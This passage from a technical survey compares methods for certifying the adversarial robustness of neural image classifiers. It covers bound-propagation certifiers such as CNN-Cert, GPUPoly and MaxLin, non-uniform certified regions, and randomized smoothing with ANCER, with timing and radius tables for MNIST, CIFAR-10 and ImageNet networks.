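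On the largest networks in the appendix, sparse Fast-Lin was faster than CNN-Cert. With 20 filters per layer, CNN-Cert took 422 seconds per image on an eight-layer MNIST network and 432 seconds on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Sparse Fast-Lin took about 60% and 70% as long, respectively. The formulas do not predict this, because the number of filters cancels out of both. On the eight-layer MNIST network, going from 10 to 20 filters made CNN-Cert 6.8 times slower, close to the factor of 8 that n³ implies, while sparse Fast-Lin became only four to five times slower. This suggests that the sparse library used the processor more efficiently as the matrices grew, so the result reflects the two programs more than kernels and matrices in general.

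The times are also noisy. For p = ∞, CNN-Cert took 2.33 seconds per image on the four-layer MNIST network in one table, 1.66 seconds in another, and 0.98 seconds in a run with 100 images. CNN-Cert uses numba, which compiles Python functions the first time they run, so part of the difference may be compilation time averaged over only ten images. This would also explain why the speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin on this network was 1.9 for p = ∞ but about 5 for the other two norms, although the choice of norm hardly changes the calculation.

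The small sample matters less for the radii. The average certified radius on the four-layer network was 0.0492 over ten images and 0.0500 over 100.

The global Lipschitz bound, a baseline computed as the product of layer norms, was much faster, taking about 0.0001 seconds per image. For p = 2 it certified an average radius of 0.257 on the two-layer MNIST network, more than CNN-Cert's 0.157. But its radius fell to 0.049 with four layers and 0.0017 with eight, while CNN-Cert certified 0.179 and 0.088. For p = ∞ the Lipschitz bound certified a much smaller radius than CNN-Cert even on the two-layer network, 0.007 against 0.042.

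### The effect of the ReLU lines

CNN-Cert's main results combine a faster way to handle convolutions with better lines for bounding the ReLUs. Only the lines made the certified regions larger, as the matching radii of 0.0406 on the four-layer MNIST network showed. With adaptive lines, CNN-Cert's radii were 11% to 36% larger than Fast-Lin's across all the purely convolutional networks.

Boopathy and colleagues also ran the comparison on two small fully connected networks with 20 neurons per layer. With parallel lines, CNN-Cert again matched Fast-Lin to within 0.1%. The adaptive lines increased the certified radius by only 2% to 4%. These networks are far smaller than the convolutional ones, so the smaller gain may not be due to the kind of layer. On the two-layer network, an exact solver found an average radius of 0.083 for p = ∞, more than twice the 0.037 that CNN-Cert certified.

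The matrix form was much slower with adaptive lines. On the eight-layer MNIST network (p = ∞), the dense matrix program took 46 seconds per image with parallel lines, while CROWN took 208 seconds with adaptive lines. CNN-Cert took about 18 seconds with either, apparently because it always keeps separate windows for the upper and lower bounds, so parallel lines save it no time.

On the largest networks, sparse Fast-Lin was faster than CNN-Cert but certified smaller radii. For p = ∞, it certified an average radius of 0.0112 on the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters, compared with CNN-Cert's 0.0147. A sparse program with adaptive lines would need a second set of coefficients. If this doubled its running time, CNN-Cert would again be faster, but Boopathy and colleagues did not test such a program.

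### Kernels on graphics processors

GPUPoly, the certifier of Müller and colleagues, brought the kernel form to graphics processors in 2020. Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the CPU version of DeepPoly, which uses the same lines and so has the same tightness. Some of the networks had ordinary training and the others had a robust kind that makes a network easier to certify. The table gives median times per image:

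| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly (CPU) | GPUPoly | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | Ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | Ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | Ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | Robust | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | Robust | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
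| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | Robust | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

(The text of the paper puts the speed-up on networks with ordinary training at no more than 250, which does not match these medians.)

The two fully connected networks serve as a control because they have no convolutional kernels for GPUPoly to use. GPUPoly sped them up about as much as it sped up the convolutional network with ordinary training, so most of that network's gain must come from the hardware and GPUPoly's general design. DeepPoly already skipped the zeros, but in a format that works poorly on GPUs.

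The much larger speed-ups on the robustly trained networks come mainly from early termination. GPUPoly first runs interval propagation, then skips the slower substitution step for every ReLU whose input range excludes zero. After robust training, few ReLUs still need that step. On ResNet-18, a residual network with 558,000 neurons, the median time was 397 seconds after ordinary adversarial training and 17 milliseconds after robust training, even though the robustly trained network was tested against much larger perturbations. A matrix program could also skip neurons by deleting their rows.

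The kernel form has a clearer advantage in memory. Müller and colleagues report that standard matrix implementations on GPUs ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons, while GPUPoly handled a residual network with 967,000. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* gives the example of a convolution with 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels. The equivalent matrix takes 17 GB at four bytes per entry, more than the 16 GB on the GPU that Müller and colleagues used.

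A matrix of coefficients between two such layers is just as large if the program stores it densely. With 3 × 3 kernels, a neuron depends on 5 × 5 positions two layers back, so the windows for the whole layer take only 0.4 GB. Ten layers back, the windows are 21 pixels wide and take about 7 GB. GPUPoly needs twice as much because it protects against rounding errors. When the coefficients do not fit, GPUPoly processes them in batches of neurons. A matrix program could do that too, but it would need more passes.

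A program that lacks the memory to store its matrices may also have to use a method with looser bounds. The full version of CROWN ran out of memory on most of the networks, so Müller and colleagues used CROWN-IBP as their GPU baseline. CROWN-IBP takes the ranges of hidden neurons from interval propagation and uses linear bounds only at the end. On the MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, it took 0.3 milliseconds per image but certified none of the 9,901 correctly classified images. GPUPoly took 266 milliseconds per image and certified 8,885.

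### Storage modes in current tools

α,β-CROWN, a current verifier that combines α-CROWN with a search over subcases, lets the user choose between the two forms. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* documents the setting for the MATLAB interface, introduced in 2026. The default mode, "patches", keeps the coefficients in windows. MathWorks describes it as efficient but warns that it may not support all architectures. The "matrix" mode is slow but supports more architectures. The documentation gives no timings for either mode.

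The underlying library, auto_LiRPA, supports convolutional, pooling and residual layers on GPUs, as *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, users choose the ReLU lines in a separate setting, which offers both parallel and adaptive lines. An experimenter can therefore hold the lines fixed and change only the storage mode, or the reverse. (The documentation describes the adaptive rule as choosing a lower slope of 1 when the upper slope exceeds one. A ReLU's upper line is never that steep, and the threshold in the original CROWN rule is one half.)

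The two forms are also equivalent for α-CROWN, which adjusts the lower slopes to tighten the bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes each α-CROWN step with the products Wᵀeᵢ and Wᵀg(α), where eᵢ selects one neuron and g(α) contains the coefficients after the ReLU lines. For a convolution, a program can compute both products with a transposed convolution. Rounding could lead the optimiser to slightly different slopes in the two forms, but both bounds would still be valid.

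*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a research tool that still builds the full matrix for each convolution. This works well for CIFAR-10 images but can use a lot of memory on larger inputs. For those, the paper recommends replacing the matrix with two functions, one that applies the convolution and one that applies its transpose.

A verifier that avoids the weight matrix still has to store coefficient matrices and adjustable slopes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) identifies memory as the bottleneck of α,β-CROWN, and gives the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs, whose dense weights alone take about 4 GB. A padded convolution with 64 filters of size 3 × 3 on a 64 × 64 greyscale image has the same number of inputs and outputs, but its kernels take only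 2.3 kilobytes. The coefficients and slopes are therefore the main use of memory for convolutional networks.

The slopes take up so much memory because α-CROWN can use a separate set of them for every neuron whose range it computes. auto_LiRPA has an option to share one set among all neurons in a layer, which saves memory on very large models but makes the bounds slightly looser.

All these timings are for uniform regions. A non-uniform budget adds little to the time needed for a single bound, but the search by Liu and colleagues needs many more bounds. If CNN-Cert computed 15 bounds per image in its search for the radius, one bound on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 20 filters took about 29 seconds, so 1,000 gradient steps would take about eight hours, even without the time to compute the gradients. At GPUPoly's speed on the 88,000-neuron MNIST network, 1,000 bounds would take less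 than five minutes.

The search also needs bounds that a program can differentiate. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which introduced auto_LiRPA, lists Fast-Lin as a CPU program that handles fully connected networks and lacks differentiable bounds. It lists ERAN, the software collection that includes GPUPoly, as lacking them too. auto_LiRPA's bounds are differentiable and cover general architectures, so it is the more natural starting point for a non-uniform search on convolutional networks.

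### Max-pooling

Max-pooling makes certified regions smaller in either form. Boopathy and colleagues tested two versions of LeNet on MNIST, one with max-pooling and one without. For p = ∞, the version with pooling was harder to attack but had a much smaller certified radius:

| LeNet on MNIST | Certified radius | Smallest successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With max-pooling | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 7% |
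| Without pooling | 0.0273 | 0.1240 | 22% |

The two versions are different networks with different weights, so the table does not isolate the effect of the pooling bound. But the large gap between the certified radius and the radius found by the attack suggests that a loose bound is at least part of the reason.

CNN-Cert bounds the maximum of several inputs between two parallel planes. Suppose a pooling window has just two inputs, a in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1]. CNN-Cert's formula gives

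⅔a + ⅓b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ ⅔a + ⅓b + ⅔.

Parallel lines around the ReLU in b + ReLU(a − b) give the same bounds as the other method for any pair of inputs whose ranges overlap. The parallel bounds that Liu and colleagues suggested therefore work for two inputs.

In the example, the upper plane reaches 2.33 at a = 2 and b = 1, although the true maximum is only 2. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) later presented Ti-Lin, which looks for better planes by minimising the volume between each plane and the function. Since the average of a linear function over a box equals its value at the centre, this means finding the valid upper plane that is lowest at the centre and the valid lower plane that is highest there. On networks with max-pooling, Ti-Lin's certified radii were up to 43% larger than DeepPoly's. The introduction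 gives the largest gain over CNN-Cert as 235.54%, but the abstract gives the largest improvement as 253.54%, so one figure is probably a misprint.

The smallest volume at the pooling layer does not guarantee the best bound for the whole network, because a pooling layer usually follows a ReLU that the certifier has already relaxed. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore consider the two layers together. Their method, MaxLin, finds the two inputs with the highest upper limits, u_i and u_j, and uses the upper plane

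u_j + (u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i).

(If input i is certain to be the largest, MaxLin uses x_i itself.) The lower plane is the input whose range has the highest midpoint. In the example, this gives

a ≤ max(a, b) ≤ ½a + 1.

The upper plane now reaches exactly 2, and the average gap between the planes falls from 0.67 to 0.50. CNN-Cert's upper plane has the same average height as MaxLin's in this example, so the smaller gap comes entirely from the lower plane. For two inputs, applying the adaptive ReLU line to b + ReLU(a − b) gives the same lower plane. MaxLin's new contribution is the upper plane. Xiao and colleagues prove that it gives the smallest volume for a ReLU and a max-pool together, provided the ReLU has the usual upper line.

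On networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, MaxLin increased the certified radius by up to 111% over CNN-Cert, 62% over DeepPoly, 49% over Ti-Lin and 40% over 3DCertify, which has its own pooling bound. MaxLin was up to 5.13 times as fast as 3DCertify and took about as long as the other three. These maximums do not show the typical gain. They are also hard to compare across papers, since Ti-Lin's largest increase over CNN-Cert is more than twice MaxLin's, even though MaxLin could certify larger radii than Ti-Lin.

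MaxLin also certified more images in less time than α,β-CROWN and two other verifiers that divide the problem into subcases. With unlimited time, these verifiers can in principle settle any case on a ReLU network, so the result depends on the time limit and on how well each verifier bounds max-pooling before it starts dividing the problem.

CNN-Cert, Ti-Lin and MaxLin all use a separate range for each input to the pooling window, which ignores the pixels that neighbouring outputs of a convolution share. For the kernel (1, 1) and the budgets ε = (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), the outputs z₀ = a₀ + a₁ and z₁ = a₁ + a₂ have half-widths of 0.4 and 0.5. The shared pixel a₁ cancels in z₀ − z₁, so the difference has a half-width of 0.3, whereas the separate ranges give 0.9. If both outputs have the same value at the original input, using the true range in z₁ + ReLU(z₀ − z₁) reduces the gap between the parallel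 lines from 0.45 to 0.15. The program can apply the network's own ReLU after the pooling, because the order does not affect the result. Both storage forms allow this improvement, but the certifier must compute an extra range for each pair of inputs it compares.

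## Non-uniform regions measured on fully connected networks

A search that needs hundreds of bounds per image is worth the computation only if the regions are much larger than uniform ones or their shape is useful in itself. Liu and colleagues looked for both benefits, but only on fully connected networks. They used the same bounds for uniform and non-uniform regions, so the differences come from the shape alone.

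### Points in a square

Liu and colleagues began with two dimensions, where regions are easy to draw. They placed ten random points in a square with coordinates from −1 to 1, gave each its own class, and labelled 10,000 more random points with the class of the nearest of the ten. A network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons learned the task with more than 99.9% accuracy. Around 20 test points, the certified rectangles covered more area than the certified squares, and much more where the network was far more sensitive to one coordinate than the other.

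Liu and colleagues judged their rectangles "reasonably tight", but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen later found them much narrower than the widest safe rectangles. They repeated the experiment with a similar network and 100 points, and used a grid search to find the widest rectangle that was truly safe. The rectangles of Liu and colleagues had at most 26% of that width on average, compared with 93% for MaRVeL's. Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues maximised area, while the grid search maximised total width. Loose linear bounds also contribute, since even for squares they certified only half the width that the exact verifier did.

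### Reaches on images

The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (32 × 32 colour photographs of house numbers). Every network had three hidden layers of equal width. Liu and colleagues trained each network twice, once normally and once adversarially, on images altered by a 20-step projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 0.1. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a reach of 0.02 is 1% of the full range. The table gives averages over test images, using the geometric mean of the reaches for non-uniform regions.

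| Dataset | Neurons per hidden layer | Training | Accuracy | Uniform reach | Non-uniform reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.183 |
| MNIST | 100 | Adversarial | 98.1% | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.425 |
| MNIST | 300 | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.133 |
| MNIST | 300 | Adversarial | 98.9% | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.769 |
| MNIST | 500 | Ordinary | 98.5% | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.129 |
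| MNIST | 500 | Adversarial | 98.8% | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.677 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | Ordinary | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.052 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | Adversarial | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.468 |
| SVHN | 1,024 | Ordinary | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.273 |
| SVHN | 1,024 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.204 |

The non-uniform regions were larger than the uniform ones in every case, but for normally trained networks on greyscale images, their reach was only 5% to 18% greater. Adversarial training raised the ratio of non-uniform to uniform reach on all three datasets.

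A linear classifier helps to explain the ratios, because its ratio equals the arithmetic mean of the features' sensitivities divided by their geometric mean. The sensitivities of 4 and 1 in the earlier example give 2.5/2 = 1.25. If half the pixels of an image shared one sensitivity and half another, the two sensitivities would differ by a factor of 2.8 at a ratio of 1.133, and by a factor of 29 at a ratio of 2.769. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network almost ignore many pixels. Liu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from histograms of the reaches. On one randomly chosen MNIST image, the adversarially trained network with 300 neurons per layer had some reaches of about 0.4, four times the training budget, while its uniform reach was 0.057.

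Other groups found similar gains for ordinary fully connected networks. Li and colleagues report asymmetric boxes on a Fashion-MNIST network that were 1.41 times as wide as the uniform ones and 1.33 times as wide as the symmetric non-uniform ones. The symmetric boxes were therefore about 1.06 times as wide as the uniform ones, close to the 1.052 in the table, although Li and colleagues used only interval propagation.

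Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen reran the original code on networks with two hidden layers, using 50 inputs for each network. The boxes it produced were 1.08 and 1.10 times as wide as uniform ones on two MNIST networks, 1.23 and 1.40 times on two Fashion-MNIST networks, and roughly 3.5 times on a CIFAR-10 network. On two networks that detect malicious PDF files from 135 features, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.07. These are ratios of arithmetic means, so the gains in volume could be lower.

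### Volume and protection

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a ratio of 1.183 multiplies the volume by 1.183⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁷. The adversarially trained network's ratio of 2.425 gives a factor of about 10³⁰². An SVHN image has 3,072 values, so the SVHN ratio of 3.273 gives a factor of about 10¹⁵⁸².

The ratio of the reaches is more useful than the volumes, because volumes this large exaggerate small differences in reach. The uniform reach of 0.0022 for SVHN, for example, has only two significant digits, and rounding alone could change the exponent of 1,582 by about 40 in either direction.

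A non-uniform box with 10⁵⁷ times the volume of the uniform box may still leave out part of it, like the rectangle in the earlier two-feature example. Suppose half the pixels have a reach of 0.0700 and the other half 0.0174. The geometric mean is 0.0349, as in the first row of the table, but an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.02 produces an input outside this box and inside the uniform one, whose reach is 0.0295.

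Every safe box has this limit, whatever its shape. Suppose the nearest adversarial example changes no pixel by more than r. A safe box must exclude that example, so at least one of its reaches must be shorter than r. Against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to the same amount, a box therefore guarantees protection only up to its smallest reach, so the MNIST means above 0.1 do not certify the adversarially trained networks against their training budget of 0.1. A user who wants both kinds of protection can compute both boxes, because the network's answer does not change within either one.

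### Maps of the reaches

Liu and colleagues also display the budget vector as an image, with darker pixels for longer reaches. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. The ordinary network's maps look like noise. The adversarially trained network's maps have short reaches near the top, where a 7 has a horizontal stroke and a 1 does not, and long reaches along the vertical stroke that both digits share. Maps for 3 against 8 and for 1 against 2 show similar patterns. These patterns are suggestive, but the evidence is only a few images from two-class problems.

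The maps also depend on the certifier. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged the reaches over 50 images for each of four MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. The longest reaches were in the background with Liu et al.'s and Li et al.'s methods, but with MaRVeL, some of the longest were on the digit or garment. A reach therefore depends on the looseness of the bounds and the choice of objective as well as the network, which weakens the case for using it to measure a feature's robustness.

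Li and colleagues tested whether short reaches identify pixels useful to an attacker. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes a misclassification, on the convolutional network LeNet for MNIST. The unrestricted attack changed 415 pixels on average, by a total of 28.8 in absolute value. When they restricted it to pixels with short reaches in the symmetric non-uniform box, it changed 73 pixels by a total of 22.7 and still succeeded on every image, but the Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.22 to 2.79. Restricting the attack to any suitable small set of pixels could have the same effect, so a stronger test would compare these pixels with ones chosen by the size of the network's gradient.

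### Similar shapes for different images

The maps of one network are similar across different images. Liu and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity of two budget vectors, which is 1 if the vectors are proportional. For the MNIST networks with 300 neurons per layer, the mean over all pairs of test images was 0.9774 after ordinary training and 0.9964 after adversarial training. The lowest values for any pair were 0.5038 and 0.9104, respectively. The mean also rose with adversarial training for SVHN and the smallest MNIST network, but fell slightly for Fashion-MNIST, from 0.9805 to 0.9752.

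Liu and colleagues note that two random vectors with entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, because all their entries are positive, but the right baseline depends on how much the reaches vary. If they varied by only 15% around their mean, two unrelated maps would score about 0.98. The gain in volume suggests they vary more than that. In the linear example, a ratio of 1.133 requires half the reaches to be 2.8 times as long as the others, and unrelated maps with that much variation would score about 0.82. The similarity therefore appears to be real, and it is strongest for the adversarially trained networks, whose reaches vary most.

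For a classifier with a single linear boundary, the best boxes for all inputs have the same proportions. Liu and colleagues infer from the high cosines that adversarially trained networks have simpler decision boundaries.

### Shared weights

Convolutional networks, which Liu and colleagues did not test, may give different results. A fully connected first layer can be sensitive to the same pixels in every image, but a convolution treats all positions alike. Suppose the kernel (2, 1) slides along four inputs and the network averages the three outputs. The result is

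(2a₀ + 3a₁ + 3a₂ + a₃)/3.

Inputs away from the edges have equal coefficients, so on a large image the best box would be almost a cube. Unlike this example, real convolutional networks have ReLUs whose slopes depend on the image, which should make the shape of the box vary with the image. Many also end in fully connected layers, which weight each position separately and can favour the same pixels for every image.

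The maps of Li and colleagues fit this account. For adversarially trained fully connected networks, every MNIST image gave a similar ellipse and every Fashion-MNIST image a shape like a coat, even when the picture showed a boot. For adversarially trained LeNets, the maps showed the outline of the particular digit or garment. Li and colleagues also computed mean cosines for 200 images per network, using the total width of the box at each pixel. The fully connected networks in this table had 300 neurons per hidden layer for MNIST and SVHN and 100 for Fashion-MNIST:

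| Dataset | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, adversarial | LeNet, ordinary | LeNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.778 | 0.873 |
| SVHN | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.782 | 0.976 |

The MNIST values for the fully connected network almost exactly match those of Liu and colleagues. LeNet's cosines are lower in every row, and two are close to the random baseline.

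Li and colleagues object that long reaches dominate the cosine, although the pixels that matter most have short ones. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much must be moved to turn one map into another. By that measure, too, the maps of adversarially trained LeNets differ more from each other than those of adversarially trained fully connected networks on all three datasets. For ordinary networks the two measures disagree, and LeNet's maps are more alike by the Wasserstein distance. Li and colleagues conclude that the regions of different images "differ greatly" in general. This is too broad, because their distances for adversarially trained fully connected MNIST networks were 0.026 to 0.036, below the 0.045 they measured between images of different digits.

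The gain in size may carry over to convolutional networks better than the common shape does. On seven fully connected networks, MaRVeL's boxes were 1.3 to 3.1 times as wide as uniform ones, with a mean of 2.2. The mean given earlier for five convolutional networks was 3.1. This comparison gives no sign that convolution reduces the gain, but it does not show that convolution increases it, because the networks and datasets differ.

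All these convolutional networks end in fully connected layers. Neither group tested a residual network, which usually averages each channel over all positions before the last layer, as in the small example above. Few others have studied the question. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks*, by Liu and colleagues, has 13 Scopus citations, according to City University of Hong Kong's listing.

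### Shapes taken from the data

A region can also get its shape from knowledge of which changes are realistic. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, allow every change δ for which

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ε is a single number, and the matrix Ω determines the shape. A budget vector corresponds to a diagonal Ω, in which a larger weight means a shorter reach. Erdemir and colleagues compare several choices:

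- **Correlations between features.** They choose Ω so that ΩᵀΩ is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which makes ‖Ωδ‖₂ the Mahalanobis distance. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9 and ε is 0.3, a change that moves both together can have length 0.41, but one that moves them in opposite directions only 0.09.
- **Importance of each feature.** They make Ω diagonal and give longer reaches to features that correlate more strongly with the class, or that have larger Shapley values, which estimate each feature's contribution to the network's output.
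- **Expert knowledge.** For malware, they perturb only the features that an attacker can alter without breaking the program.

Liu and colleagues' search gives the most influential features short reaches, whereas Erdemir and colleagues use importance weights to give them long ones because they expect attackers to exploit those features. Maximising volume also rules out fixing a feature completely, because a single reach of zero makes the volume zero.

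For certification, they extend a linear-programming method that replaces each ReLU with the triangle between its two lower lines, 0 and z, and its upper line. Solving the full program would be slow, so the method computes a valid lower bound on the margin from the dual problem, with a calculation much like back-propagation. At the input, the region enters through the term

ε · ‖Ω⁻¹ν‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

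and ν lists the coefficients on the input features. For a box, this is the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times its reach, exactly as in linear bound propagation. (The formula as printed requires a symmetric Ω. Otherwise the inverse must be transposed.)

They tested the certificates on 1,000 spam accounts from Twitter, each described by 31 numbers such as the ratio of followers to accounts followed. One network had adversarial training with uniform perturbations, and the other with perturbations shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts. With ε = 0.3, the method certified these shares:

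| Region | Network with uniform training | Network with non-uniform training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Shapley values | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Correlation with the class | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.2% | 81.3% |

Non-uniform training helped in every row. The differences between rows are much larger, but they are hard to interpret because the regions may differ in size, and a smaller region is generally easier to certify. A region's volume is that of the uniform region divided by the determinant of Ω. Erdemir and colleagues standardise the features, so at equal ε the Mahalanobis region for the whole dataset is smaller than the uniform one whenever features are correlated. In the example with correlation 0.9, it has 44% of the uniform region's area.

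Erdemir and colleagues define the importance weights so that none exceeds 1. At equal ε, the weighted regions would therefore contain the uniform one and should be harder to certify, so they presumably scaled the regions differently for this experiment. The table is evidence that the detector resists the changes they consider realistic, but not that its safe regions are larger than uniform ones.

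All their networks have four fully connected layers, which suits tabular data because the columns have no natural order, so a kernel that combines neighbouring columns has no local pattern to use. A convolutional certifier could use their diagonal matrices directly as budgets for each pixel in an image. A full covariance matrix would mix distant pixels and lose sparsity, as a rotated box does.

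## Non-uniform certificates by sampling on convolutional networks

Randomized smoothing runs the network on noisy copies of the input and counts how often the network predicts each class. It computes no bounds from a layer's weights, so it does not depend on their sparsity.

### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the trained network, reduced to the class it predicts. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when random noise n is added to the input:

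g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + n) = c).

In the standard version, every feature gets independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ. Write p_A for the probability of the most likely class and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

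Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof considers every classifier that assigns class A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. For a change in a given direction, the most vulnerable of these classifiers has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to that direction, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving x that far puts it on the boundary, where half the noisy copies fall on each side. For any other classifier with the same p_A, including any neural network, x must move at least as far in that direction before class A loses its majority. The argument doesn't depend on the layers of f, so it holds whether they are convolutional or fully connected, and whether or not max-pooling follows them.

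*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as applicable to any classifier without modification. The proof does hold for any classifier, but the network should be trained on noisy images. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results of *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), certified accuracy fell sharply for networks trained only on clean images.

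No one can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates it. Eiras and colleagues use the standard settings of 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 100,000 more to compute a lower limit on p_A, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get class A, the limit is about 0.989, and σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.15. Even if all 100,000 get class A, the limit is only 0.99993, so the radius can never exceed 3.81σ. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify.

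The certificates therefore hold with high probability, not with certainty. If a program certified all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, up to ten of the limits would be wrong on average. Sampling is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image, and trains a second network to predict the votes instead of sampling them.

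The guarantee is also for g rather than the original network f, whereas the deterministic certifiers prove a property of f itself. The network f may misclassify a point inside the region certified for g, as long as it classifies enough noisy copies of that point correctly. To get the protection, a user has to deploy g, which runs f many times for each prediction.

### Unequal noise

Now give each feature its own noise level σᵢ. Dividing every feature by its σᵢ turns the noise back into equal noise of standard deviation 1, and the network with rescaled inputs is just another classifier, so the same theorem applies. In the original units, g gives the same answer for every change δ with

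√(Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This region is an ellipsoid that extends rσᵢ along feature i, so its budget vector is εᵢ = rσᵢ. Eiras and colleagues use this certificate in their method, ANCER. They derive it from the fact that Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when distance is measured in units of the noise. The noise alone guarantees this value, so the derivation doesn't require bounds on layer norms.

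To compare ellipsoids of different shapes, they use the proxy radius,

r · (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σₙ)^(1/n),

which is the geometric mean of the reaches. Liu and colleagues report the same mean for their boxes.

The earlier linear classifier, with a margin of 2 and sensitivities of 4 and 1, shows how unequal noise helps. Under noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, its margin has a standard deviation of √(16σ₁² + σ₂²), and r is 2 divided by that standard deviation.

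| Noise levels | p_A | r | Reaches | Proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 97.4% | 1.94 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.125 and 0.50 | 99.8% | 2.83 | 0.35 and 1.41 | 0.71 |

The geometric mean of the noise levels is 0.25 in both rows. With less noise on the sensitive feature, fewer copies cross the decision boundary, and r rises. The resulting regions are the best circle and the best ellipse found earlier.

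### ANCER on residual networks

ANCER searches for the noise levels separately for each image. It starts from the best single noise level for that image and takes 100 gradient steps to increase the proxy radius, using 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The objective also favors ellipsoids with a longer shortest axis, because Eiras and colleagues want the ellipsoid to contain the best ball.

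In the linear example, the best circle already touches the decision boundary, so no larger ellipse can contain it. The constraint is looser for a network because changing the noise also changes g, which moves the boundary.

Eiras and colleagues tested ANCER on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, trained with several published smoothing methods. The table gives average radii, counting misclassified images as having radius zero. The "inner ball" is the largest ball inside ANCER's ellipsoid.

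| Dataset and training method | Equal noise, fixed | Equal noise, chosen per image | ANCER, inner ball | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.834 | 1.011 | 1.224 | 1.573 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.970 | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 1.287 | 1.428 | 1.807 | 1.965 |

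ANCER's average proxy radius is 38% to 61% larger than the average radius with equal noise chosen per image. Only part of this gain comes from stretching the region. On ImageNet, the proxy radius is only 9% larger than the radius of the inner ball, so most of the gain there comes from a larger ball. On one CIFAR-10 network, Eiras and colleagues found that the smallest noise level was about the same as with equal noise but r was clearly larger, so the smoothed classifier had become more confident. These gains are therefore not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who changed the region around a fixed network.

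With noise drawn evenly from an interval instead, ANCER certifies regions that limit a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the input. On ImageNet, the proxy radius rose from 0.73 to 1.51 while the radius of the largest uniform region inside stayed at 0.73, so the whole gain came from the shape.

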